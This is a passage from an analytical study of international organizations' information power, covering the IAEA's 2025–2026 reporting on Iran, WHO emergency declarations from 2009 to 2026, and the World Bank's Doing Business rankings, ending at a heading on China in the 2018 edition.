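In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to give inspectors prompt access, and they reached Marivan that August. They could not enter the test site's control bunker, which Iran later demolished. Iran told the agency that scavengers had pulled down another building there for its iron. Albright and colleagues describe a hasty demolition after the inspectors' first request to visit.

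Inspectors found a further problem through routine accounting in March 2022, when they measured uranium that Iran had dissolved at a conversion plant and the amount did not match Iran's declaration. In February 2024 Iran supplied corrected accounts, which indicated that it had under-reported the uranium at a Tehran laboratory twenty years earlier. It withdrew the corrections that October.

Iran's main objection is that the agency relied on forgeries and photographs from Israel, Iran's enemy. This objection has some force for the alleged bomb research, which the staff could hardly have reconstructed without documents, but none for the particles and the dissolved uranium, which inspectors collected or measured themselves. The particles show that uranium was present at the sites, though not what anyone did with it.

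### The report of 31 May 2025

Member states, not the staff, set the timing of the IAEA's fullest account. In November 2024 Britain, France and Germany, with American support, proposed a resolution asking Director General Rafael Grossi for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" by spring 2025 at the latest. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is his response. The deadline suited the sponsors because their power to restore earlier UN sanctions on Iran, through a procedure called snapback, would lapse later in 2025.

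Iran claims that Grossi had not wanted the resolution. He had just visited Tehran, and Iran says the vote wrecked an initiative on its highly enriched uranium that the two sides had agreed on. Iran has an obvious interest in giving this account, but if it is accurate, the sponsors overrode the Director General's diplomacy to obtain his report.

The staff's 22-page report linked the four sites for the first time. It concluded that three of them had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme", and that Iran had kept leftover material or equipment at the fourth, Turquzabad. The staff reported that Iran had processed uranium at least twice in 2003 for neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. They also reported that Iran had carried out four explosive tests at Marivan of a full-scale hemispherical system of the kind that compresses a bomb's core. The staff had conclusive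 evidence that Iran had gained inside knowledge of the agency's work by obtaining confidential documents, including questions that inspectors were planning to ask.

The IAEA dated the structured program to the early 2000s and before, and the report did not accuse Iran of building a weapon in 2025. The staff had no information on whether Iran had carried out a larger test it had planned at Marivan. They also could not determine whether the missing uranium still existed, since Iran might have used it up or mixed it with declared material.

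Outside experts disagreed about how much this added. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls the case compelling but "not revelatory". Albright and colleagues, who wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, complained that the staff had left out much of the archive, particularly evidence that Iran had designed its underground plant at Fordow to make weapon-grade uranium.

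Iran made the opposite complaint, saying that the Board's request had mentioned two locations while the staff wrote about four, and that the Board had closed these matters in 2015. It also said that the staff had never asked it about some of the new allegations. If so, this was a flaw, because readers could not know whether Iran had an answer. On the closed files, the staff distinguished between questions that were "no longer outstanding" and those they considered resolved. Few delegates probably noticed the difference when the agency first used the phrase.

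### Nineteen votes before, nineteen after

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019, "as detailed in" Grossi's report, constituted non-compliance. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, a delay the sponsors described as a final opportunity for Tehran.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | Call on Iran to cooperate | 20 | 2 | 12 |
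| 21 November 2024 | Request for the comprehensive report | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demand for a full account of Iran's uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demand for inventories and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The 2024 counts come from the United States Institute of Peace's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* and *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, and the June 2025 count comes from AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia and China voted against all six resolutions.

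The Board's membership changes once a year, in September, so the same 35 states were members in November 2024 and June 2025. Nineteen supported the request for the report, and the same number supported the finding after it came out. The day before its release, diplomats told Reuters that the United States would lead the drafting of the motion. Iran International (2025) relays a European official's remark that there were "already no doubts" about Iran's breaches. Of the eighteen states that joined the United States in June, twelve were NATO members or other close military allies, according to the list in *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025).

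The report therefore probably changed few minds. It may still have kept the nineteen governments together, because a finding of non-compliance is much more serious than a request for information, and some of them might have balked at it without a new report from the staff. But in 2005 the Board had made such a finding with a report that was 22 months old. The sponsors' prior aims explain the timing and most of the votes, while the staff supplied the grounds for the finding, and governments without their own inspectors or satellites had little other evidence.

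### The charge of a pretext

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, accused Grossi of obscuring the truth in a "biased" report. According to Baghaei, quoted in Dawn, Western governments used the report to craft the resolution, and Israel used the resolution as a "final pretext" for war.

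Grossi had told CNN that his report "could hardly be a basis for military action" and that such action was a political decision. News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report 'hardly' justification for attack on Iran*, an archived news article, also records him saying that the agency had no indication of a systematic Iranian program to produce a nuclear weapon. Baghaei answered that this came too late. Tehran was angry that Grossi said this only after the bombing had started, whereas ElBaradei's similar statement in 2003 had angered Washington.

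An attack of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the vote cannot have prompted Israel to plan it, although the vote may have affected the date. Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA's credibility* notes that Israel did not cite the resolution as its justification. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'* reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu instead argued that Iran could produce a weapon "in a very short time".

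Israel's foreign ministry, however, welcomed the resolution and claimed that it confirmed a "systematic clandestine nuclear weapons programme", though the Board had made no such finding. Alvira points out that inspectors look for signs that a state may have diverted material and do not have to prove that it has a weapons program, so people easily read too much into a finding of non-compliance. The secretariat could choose its own words carefully, but it could not control how a government at war interpreted them.

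Iranian officials also accused Grossi of being passive towards the attackers. On 13 June he had reminded the Board of resolutions that describe armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the UN Charter. He had also repeated that nobody should ever attack such facilities, but Iran did not consider these statements enough.

### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors cannot weigh every container of uranium every week, so they measure each one once, close it with a seal that reveals tampering, and often point a camera at it. As long as the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, they can treat the old measurement as current. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If it is lost, inspectors have to measure again, and new measurements cannot show where a missing container went.

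The agency's first loss of continuity of knowledge in Iran concerned centrifuges. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring under the 2015 deal. A stopgap arrangement kept the cameras running, but the staff would see the recordings only if Iran returned to the deal. In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran in a resolution, Iran had the agency remove all this monitoring equipment. As a result, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued two weeks before the first bombs fell, described a loss of knowledge about centrifuge production. Grossi has since written that the agency cannot restore this knowledge. Iran could have put an unknown number of centrifuges in a place that inspectors have never seen.

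The agency next lost knowledge of the uranium itself. It stopped inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June 2025 to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the declared material at every nuclear facility in the country.

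The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's report of 4 June 2026, Iran then had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. Murphy (2026) notes in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that this would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's own yardstick, if enriched further. If inspectors return and find 400 kilograms, they might never find out whether the other 41, nearly enough for one bomb, are scattered under the rubble or whether Iran has moved them.

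Iran blames the attackers. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued in Dawn's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from nuclear watchdog* that one cannot bomb safeguarded facilities and then use the consequences "as a grievance against Iran". He has a point about the bombed plants, where inspections ended because of the attacks. But Iran's refusal to let inspectors return has prolonged the gap, and Grossi maintains that no technical obstacle prevents their return. Iran also chose to end the monitoring of its centrifuges, a decision unrelated to the bombing. It did so after the United States had abandoned the deal that provided for the monitoring.

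### What each resolution cost the inspectors

An analyst quoted in RFE/RL's *Iran's Deal With UN Nuclear Watchdog Not Enough To Halt Snapback* (2025) expected Iran to use its relationship with the agency as "a sort of rheostat", adjusting it to gain leverage. Iran had already been doing this for years. It responded to the Board's resolution of June 2022 by removing the agency's cameras, to the resolution of November 2024 by starting up advanced centrifuges, and to the finding of June 2025 by announcing a new enrichment plant.

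The clearest example came that autumn. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Grossi said it covered all facilities, while Iran said it "does not create access" (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog says new Iran deal covers 'all facilities'*, 2025). Later that month the Europeans' snapback restored the old UN sanctions. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report the location, quantity and enrichment of Iran's uranium, which he could learn only through inspections or from Iran itself. Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) adds that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, so the Board's request may have done little damage.

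Still, the secretariat loses access over votes that it does not cast. A Director General who wants to keep inspectors in a country has a reason to write gently about it, and ElBaradei's critics suspected him of doing so. Grossi's 2026 reports were blunt, but by then he had little access left to protect.

### "Unable to draw a conclusion"

Every year the staff try to reach a conclusion about the nuclear material in each country under safeguards. In January 2026 they warned Iran that without declarations and access they could not conclude that no material had been diverted. In his annual report for 2025, Grossi wrote that the agency could not draw a conclusion about Iran's previously declared material, but he did not claim that Iran had diverted any of it.

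The difference matters less in law than one might expect, because Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets the Board act when the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The staff's lack of knowledge can therefore be grounds for a decision, provided that they report it. The Board's resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), invokes that article and repeats, almost word for word, Grossi's judgment that the lack of access was a matter of proliferation concern and of compliance.

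On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) presents the referral as a procedural step that the Statute requires after a finding of non-compliance. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral lacked a legal basis and would politicize a technical matter. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), Baghaei noted that about a third of the Board had opposed the referral or withheld support.

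Support had nevertheless grown from 19 to 23 votes since the previous November, again with the same members on the Board. Over those months the agency learned less and less about Iran. Its repeated statements that it could verify almost nothing may have persuaded more governments than the comprehensive report did, though diplomatic pressure and the renewed war could also explain the change.

The referral had little practical effect. Russia and China can veto any new measure, and the old sanctions were already back. To restore them, the three European governments only had to notify the Council that they believed Iran was breaking the 2015 deal. Neither they nor the governments that went to war needed a finding from the Board.

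### Who can still see

The staff have followed much of what has happened since through satellite images that anyone can buy. Early in 2026 they noticed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and they asked to inspect the complex. Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack. Just before the 2025 war, Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location.

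States with intelligence services claim to know more than the IAEA. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Two weeks later, Iran's ambassador to the agency said the same. The agency could not confirm either statement.

In November 2026 Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran had told him that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to the Associated Press (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). When the Board met on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors had seen only the undamaged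 power plant at Bushehr in the preceding quarter.

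## The WHO and the declaration of health emergencies

Only the Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alert for an outbreak that threatens several countries. Member states do not vote on it. The Director-General both reports the findings and decides what they mean, whereas the IAEA divides these roles between its Director General, who reports what inspectors found, and its Board of Governors.

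An emergency declaration does not oblige any government to act. It comes with temporary recommendations on matters such as testing, treatment and travel, which governments may disregard. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The secretariat therefore has influence only if governments respond to a declaration, for example by sending money or keeping a border open.

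### From SARS to an expert committee

In early 2003 a new lung disease, SARS, spread from southern China to other countries. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on such outbreaks, required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO's staff nevertheless issued a worldwide alert and advised travellers to postpone trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong province, and later to Beijing and Toronto. The regulations did not give the staff this power, and the staff did not wait for the affected governments to agree. Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew its advice on Toronto after a week.

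Member states rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005. As *Global Public Health Security* explains, governments now had to report any event that might be an international emergency, whatever the disease. The new rules gave the Director-General explicit authority to declare an international emergency, but required the Director-General to consult an Emergency Committee of outside experts.

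Weber described rulers who set up councils of experts to keep their officials in check. The Emergency Committee resembles such a council, except that the Director-General, the official it is supposed to check, chooses its members.

### Who knows what at each step

An event counts as a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) if it is extraordinary, poses a health risk to other states through international spread, and may require a coordinated international response. The process usually starts in the affected state, where officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it might spread abroad, and whether it might lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours. WHO staff may also learn of an outbreak from other sources and ask the government to verify it, but like IAEA inspectors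 seeking access to a plant, they cannot force the government to cooperate.

Dolea, who headed the WHO unit that runs the process, describes the next steps in *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*. Staff make a rapid risk assessment and consider whether the event should go to a committee. Under Articles 48 and 49, the Director-General picks the members from a roster of experts, including at least one nominee of the affected state. The Director-General also sets the agenda, supplies the information and can propose recommendations for the committee to discuss. The affected state may present its views but may not ask for a postponement. The committee elects a chair and writes a short report, and the Director-General then makes the final decision.

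Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider, including information from the affected state, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence and the risk of interference with international traffic. The affected state has no veto, but if it and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the matter goes to the committee. The World Health Assembly, in which all member states meet, becomes involved only when an emergency lasts a long time, as when the Assembly endorsed further temporary recommendations for polio and COVID-19.

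| Step | Who decides | What they know that others may not |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the WHO | The affected state | Cases, deaths and laboratory results |
| Convening a committee | The Director-General | Confidential reports from states and the staff's risk assessment |
| Advising | The experts | How similar diseases behave |
| Declaring | The Director-General | All the papers, plus the committee's advice |
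| Responding | Each government | Its own hospitals, borders and budget |

The experts on the emergency committee have technical skill but little data of their own. Villarreal (2022), in *Pandemics, Expertise and Deliberation at the International Level*, describes the committee as a "black box" that works with whatever the Director-General and the states provide. He considers this dependence the main limit on its decisions. No state can legally challenge the Director-General's choice of experts or a refusal to convene them. In 2014 the WHO published its notification of Ebola in West Africa on 23 March, but the committee first met on 6 August and could not give formal advice before then because nobody had asked for it.

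Other governments see less information than the experts on the emergency committee do. A review of how the International Health Regulations worked during COVID-19 recommended that the WHO give all governments the documents it gives the committee. In 2023 Dolea listed the WHO's responses to the review. The committee's reports now include dissenting views, without names, but her list contains no step on sharing the documents.

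### Influenza, 2009

The first committee met by teleconference on 25 April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to the *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. It discussed a new influenza virus, H1N1, and Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency the same day.

Chan did not disclose who sat on the committee because a declaration could benefit drug companies and she wanted to protect the members from outside pressure. Villarreal thinks this seemed reasonable at the time but backfired, because critics suspected the WHO of hiding conflicts of interest. In 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that scientists who had advised the WHO on planning for a pandemic had also done paid work for companies that stood to gain.

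Governments that did not know who the advisers were could not tell whether to discount their advice. But ties to industry do not mean that the advice was wrong, and a new influenza virus that had appeared in more than one country was a plausible emergency regardless of who sat on the committee. Critics also attacked the WHO's later, separate decision to declare an influenza pandemic.

The WHO has named the members of later committees. Chan was able to keep the names secret because the regulations did not cover disclosure. The same discretion allowed the secretariat to change the practice without an amendment to the regulations.

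### Ebola, 2018 to 2019

In August 2018 an Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October the committee advised against declaring an emergency, and it did so twice more over the next eight months. By its third meeting, on 14 June 2019, the disease had killed more than 1,300 people and crossed into Uganda.

According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019), the committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and might spread further abroad, but found that the response "would not be enhanced by formal Temporary Recommendations". allAfrica's *WHO Under Pressure Over Ebola Response* quotes the committee's acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, telling reporters that there was "nothing to gain" from a declaration and potentially "a lot to lose".

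The definition of a PHEIC includes whether the event potentially requires a coordinated international response, but not whether declaring one would help, and the same statement urged the international community to step up funding and support. The lawyer David Fidler accused the committee of having "inserted language that the IHR does not contain". Pielke quotes this criticism in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* and sees a wider problem of unclear criteria and secret deliberations.

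The committee did have a practical reason for its caution. Governments often react to an alarm by restricting travel and trade, which can keep out aid workers and supplies. Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic as one of several factors, but that risk is not part of the definition the committee claimed to apply.

On 17 July the committee changed its advice, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency. The main stated reason was a first case in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people near the Rwandan border. Members also wanted the world to pay more attention, another consideration that the definition does not mention.

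The committee itself had listed the facts that critics thought met the definition, so missing data do not explain the delay. Jeremy Farrar, who directed the medical charity Wellcome, knew the outbreak well and thought a declaration would have been justified in June. He expected it to bring more political support and money. But as an outside expert, he could not issue the official assessment. The experts on the committee had the advantage because they could decide how to interpret the definition, and Tedros accepted their interpretation. The published record does not show whether he had wanted a different one.

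### COVID-19, January 2020

In January 2020 the Chinese authorities held the decisive information because they had the patients and most of the laboratory results. On 3 January they answered a WHO request to verify reports of unexplained pneumonia. Tedros convened a committee on 22 January and invited China to present the situation. The members disagreed, so he called them back the next day, after China had introduced new containment measures in Wuhan. Japan, South Korea and Thailand, which had also found cases, presented their own situations.

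According to Villarreal, a slight majority of the committee opposed a declaration, mostly because they thought they had too little information, and the committee asked China for more. The published statement did not specify what was missing, and outsiders learned more from journalists' interviews with members. Tedros accepted the advice to wait. On 30 January, after the virus had spread to more countries, the committee agreed that there was an emergency, and Tedros declared one.

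China's control of the data probably contributed to the delay, since the members who wanted to wait cited a lack of information. But nearly half the committee thought the same material was sufficient, and Tedros could have sided with them. Villarreal finds that the WHO was particularly deferential to the Chinese government in these weeks and suggests that it needed Chinese data and could not compel China to provide them. An IAEA Director General who wants to keep inspectors in a country faces a similar problem. Tedros may also simply have found the majority's view convincing.

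The members also had no middle option, and their statement complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. Experts who believe that an outbreak is serious but uncertain must still advise either that it is an emergency or that it is not. The rules would have made their advice vague even if every expert had been unbiased.

The effect of the week's delay is hard to judge. Jee (2020), a member of the committee, explains in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the declaration was to alert countries with weak public health systems so that they could prepare. Those countries had the fewest information sources of their own and so the most to lose from a late warning, but an earlier one might not have led them to act.

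On travel, governments with strong views of their own did not defer to the WHO, and its secretariat mostly followed their lead. The WHO at first advised all countries against restricting travel, without citing scientific evidence. A growing number of governments imposed restrictions anyway, and eventually China did too. The WHO changed its wording within days, and the committee adopted more qualified advice at its next meeting, in April.

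### Mpox, 2022

When Villarreal wrote his account, Directors-General had always followed their committees' advice on whether to declare an emergency. This ended with mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. Britain notified the WHO of a case in May 2022, and the disease then appeared in many countries that had not had outbreaks before. In June the committee advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July but could not reach a consensus, and two days later Tedros declared one.

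In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025) count this decision as the first time a Director-General overruled a committee. Dolea records only that the committee had not agreed. Either way, Tedros could not present the decision as the experts' verdict, which he had done with his decisions in 2019 and 2020.

Many countries were finding and testing their own mpox cases, so no single government controlled the facts. The experts were at least as qualified as the secretariat to interpret those facts. They knew that few patients were severely ill and that the virus was spreading in new places, but they disagreed about which mattered more. Tedros prevailed because the regulations gave him the decision, not because he knew more. The episode is good evidence of his autonomy, but it does not show that the declaration changed how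 governments responded.

### How committees explain their advice

The WHO has no formula for declaring a PHEIC, so researchers can't check its decisions against one, as they can with the verdicts of IMF staff. They can only compare one committee's reasons with another's. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, did this for all nine events that had gone to a committee by early 2020. They read the official statements from 66 meetings and noted which of the three criteria each statement cited, in what words, and which other factors it mentioned. They left out press conferences because the topics covered there depended on journalists' questions.

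The committees applied the criteria inconsistently. In its first statement on Zika, in 2016, the Zika committee recommended declaring an emergency without stating that any of the three criteria applied. The same year, the yellow fever committee cited a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, but advised against a declaration. The committees called H1N1 and Zika "extraordinary" partly because of gaps in knowledge about the viruses, but never used the word for MERS, a respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus, or at the first two meetings on COVID-19. They cited the annual pilgrimage to Mecca as a reason to continue the polio emergency, but not as a risk factor for MERS, although most MERS outbreaks were in the Middle East.

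Hemmat and colleagues extended the comparison to 101 statements on ten events, from April 2009 to November 2023. They read the statements for recurring themes rather than starting from the three criteria. One author did the coding, so the themes depend somewhat on that person's judgment. They too found that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently. Statements averaged about 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,990 since. The mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria clearly when advising on a declaration, but the statement that ended the mpox emergency did not go through them in the same way.

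In the first case, H1N1 in 2009, Mullen and colleagues report that the committee found all three conditions met, but Hemmat and colleagues find no explicit mention that the event was extraordinary. If researchers looking for the criteria cannot agree on whether a statement contains them, a health ministry that has to decide within days is unlikely to do better.

Neither study can show who caused the inconsistency. Each event has its own committee, so different experts may have interpreted the criteria differently. They may also have reasoned more carefully in private than their statements suggest. The Director-General may have influenced them by choosing the members or the papers they received. Mullen and colleagues point out that no committee had included an expert in global health law. Both teams want a standard interpretation of the criteria, which would let governments compare a decision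 with its stated grounds.

Heath, who studied the WHO's handling of swine flu and Ebola, proposes "forced dissent" as one of three design principles for emergency decisions. The idea resembles Henning's proposal for opposing teams at the IMF. Forced dissent would help most when committee members share the secretariat's assumptions. The committees on COVID-19 and mpox already had plenty of dissent, but outsiders could not see the evidence behind it.

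### The amended regulations and Ebola in 2026

In 2024 member states agreed to amend the regulations. The amendments, which took effect in September 2025, add a level of alarm above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or may soon do so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt societies. Tedros had asked in 2020 for intermediate levels of alarm, and the review after COVID-19 had proposed a formal warning for events that fall short of a PHEIC. The amendments did not add a level below the PHEIC, so a committee that is unsure whether an outbreak is an emergency must still advise either for or against declaring one.

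The amendments also set up a committee of states to help implement the regulations. In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, Switzer and Eccleston-Turner (2025) count the committee among the significant innovations but judge the amendments far too weak overall. The Director-General keeps the power to declare an emergency.

On 15 May 2026, Congo and Uganda each confirmed an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros consulted both governments and declared an emergency before any committee had met. allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* quotes him as saying that no Director-General had done this before.

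The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement of 17 May, goes through all three criteria but cites only the definition to explain why the event was not a pandemic emergency. Congo had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda had two confirmed cases. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the reported case count. The WHO corrected the statement the same day because a case in Kinshasa had turned out to be negative.

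This shortcut predates the amendments. Under the earlier text of Article 12, a Director-General who agreed with the affected state that there was an emergency had to consult the committee on temporary recommendations. The text did not clearly require the committee to meet before the declaration, but it listed the committee's advice among the factors the Director-General had to consider when deciding whether there was an emergency. Tedros maintained that he had followed the regulations, and the wording supports him, though it also gives critics grounds to object.

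The Director-General can declare an emergency fastest when the affected state agrees that there is one, which is also when the secretariat is least likely to face an information monopoly. In its statement, the WHO thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness". If an affected state disputes the emergency, the Director-General has to go through the committee, which may lack information because that state has withheld it.

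The committee met on 19 May, and WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that its advice "aligned with" the declaration. This is weak evidence that the experts would have reached the same view on their own, since disagreeing would have meant contradicting a declaration that was already public. The IMF's directors were in a similar position in 2010, when they voted on the Greek loan after it had been announced. The committee could still influence the temporary recommendations, which Tedros issued three days later.

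The alarm has since proved justified. By 17 November, according to the WHO (2026), Congo had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. In May neither the governments nor the secretariat knew how far the virus had spread, so waiting for the committee would probably have added little information.

The declaration's effect is less clear. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) credits Uganda with bringing its outbreak under control, with no new cases since 16 July, but calls the rapid growth in Congo a matter of "grave concern". Both countries were under the same declaration and had received much the same advice. Uganda had only two confirmed cases at the start, while Congo faced a much larger outbreak in a region at war.

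## The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, has no authority over how its members regulate business. But from 2003 its staff published an annual report, Doing Business, on how easy each country's rules made it to start and run a firm. From 2006 they also ranked all the countries it covered, and many governments changed their laws to improve their rank. Scholars call this governance by indicators, in which an organization publishes figures that compare states and states act to look better in them.

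### From questionnaire to rank

The Doing Business team, about 60 staff and consultants, wrote questionnaires on ten topics, such as starting a business, paying taxes and enforcing a contract, and sent them to experts in each country. Global Issues' *It Is Time to End the Controversial World Bank's Doing Business Report* (2020) explains that most questions concerned a standard case, such as a small firm in the largest commercial city. Analysts turned the answers into figures, three colleagues checked them in turn, and other departments commented on a draft. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, counts about 490,000 data points a year, which the team condensed into 41 indicators for 190 economies.

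Each indicator's score showed how far a country was from the best performance anywhere, according to the World Bank's *About Doing Business*. The total score was the simple average of the ten topic scores. For the 2020 edition, the World Bank's *Ease of Doing Business in China* gives China topic scores from 60.0 for getting credit to 95.4 for getting electricity. They average 77.9, and China ranked 31st.

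A country's rank also depended on how close other countries' scores were to its own. Suppose a country has a total of 60.0 and eight others have totals between 60.1 and 60.9. If one of its ten topic scores rises by 10 points, its total rises by 1 point and it passes all eight. If its nearest rival were two points ahead, the same improvement would not change its rank. Credit was worth up to 20 marks, 12 for legal rights and 8 for credit information. If each mark counts equally, two more marks for the country's lending laws would raise its credit score by 10 points.

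### Why governments cared

Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, argue that the ranking influenced governments through other audiences rather than through the direct pressure the Bank could apply with its loans. Investors used it as a shortcut for judging countries, voters and opposition parties used it to judge ministers, and officials knew that a poor rank reflected badly on their department. Parts of the index also helped determine which countries received American development aid from the Millennium Challenge Corporation.

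Within a year of the first ranking, leaders of several countries, including Algeria, Malawi and Mali, had reportedly asked the Bank how to improve their countries' positions, rather than how to regulate better. Vladimir Putin set a target of 20th place for Russia by 2018. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms.

India went further than most countries to improve its ranking. Narendra Modi promised to raise it from 130 to 50, and later to 30. His government drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators, and ranked India's states in the same way. It also lobbied the Doing Business team for a better score. When India climbed thirty places in a single year, Modi devoted a major speech to it. Doshi and colleagues concede that he would probably have pursued business reforms anyway, but the index helped determine which ones he chose.

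### How much did the ranking change?

Many countries were already cutting red tape before 2006, so later reforms might have happened without the ranking. Doshi and colleagues therefore tested whether the pace of reform changed that year. They used data on 134 countries and four measures of the burden of starting a firm: the number of procedures, the days they took, their cost and the minimum capital required. They controlled for income, growth, type of government, World Bank loans and fixed differences between countries.

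All four burdens were lower after 2006 than the model would otherwise predict. But when the researchers allowed for a steady downward trend, only two results remained, both statistically weak. Costs were about 5 per cent lower than expected in a given year, and the number of procedures was about 2 per cent lower. In the model, much of each year's change carries over into the next, so a lasting effect would eventually reach about 15 per cent for costs and 9 per cent for procedures.

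Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest. The Bank ranked all the countries at once, so there was no unranked group for comparison, and something else that changed around 2006 may have contributed to the effects. But the test could understate the effect of the rankings, because the Bank had been publishing the underlying data since 2002 and had released lists of the best and worst performers in 2005.

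Countries with reform committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 in other countries. They also gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 elsewhere, which suggests that they picked reforms that counted towards the ranking. The committees may not have caused these differences, because governments that care about their rank are more likely to set one up.

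In an experiment, Doshi and colleagues asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. One group also read that the country ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the rank of 30th were 1.1 points more likely to recommend investing than those who saw 130th. Compared with seeing no rank, the poor rank lowered the score by about one point, while the good rank made no clear difference. Real investors have far more information, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller. But the result suggests that ministers had reason to fear a bad rank, whether or not it was accurate.

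Accuracy was a serious problem because the index mostly measured formal rules. In a 2011 study cited by Doshi and colleagues, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett compared the index with surveys of firms and found that the rules had little to do with how long firms actually waited. A government could therefore improve its ranking by changing a law even if officials did not follow it.

### Romer and Chile

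The first public dispute over manipulation came in January 2018, when Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, suggested that changes to the formula had pushed Chile down the ranking under its socialist president, Michelle Bachelet, and might have been politically motivated. He left the Bank that month. *The World Bank's Deregulation Guide Goes Down in Flames* notes that the Bank never conceded political bias.

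A new formula can be an improvement and still shift the ranks of countries that have changed nothing. Outsiders can detect this by recalculating earlier ranks with a constant formula, as long as the component scores are public. They cannot use this method to show why the staff changed the formula or to detect false data. Bank staff had altered China's data three months before Romer spoke out, and the dispute over Chile did not reveal this.

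In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer recalls that he was responsible for the 2017 edition and says that later events justified his concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

### China in the 2018 edition

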